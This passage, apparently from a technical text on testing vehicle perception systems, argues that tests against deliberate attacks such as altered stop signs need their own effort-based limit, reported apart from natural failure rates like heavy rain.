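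Tests of attacks need a separate limit, because past frequencies do not restrict what an attacker will choose. The maker can base this limit on the effort an attacker might make, such as hours of work, number of attempts or cost of equipment, and report the results separately from the natural failure rate. Vassilev and colleagues included weather, parked vehicles and deliberately altered signs in one programme, so the share of scenarios that failed would not estimate the risk from either natural conditions or attacks. Their models' predictions for an altered stop sign were already uncertain in clear weather, and extending the rain test from 144 to 240 mm/h would not address that problem.
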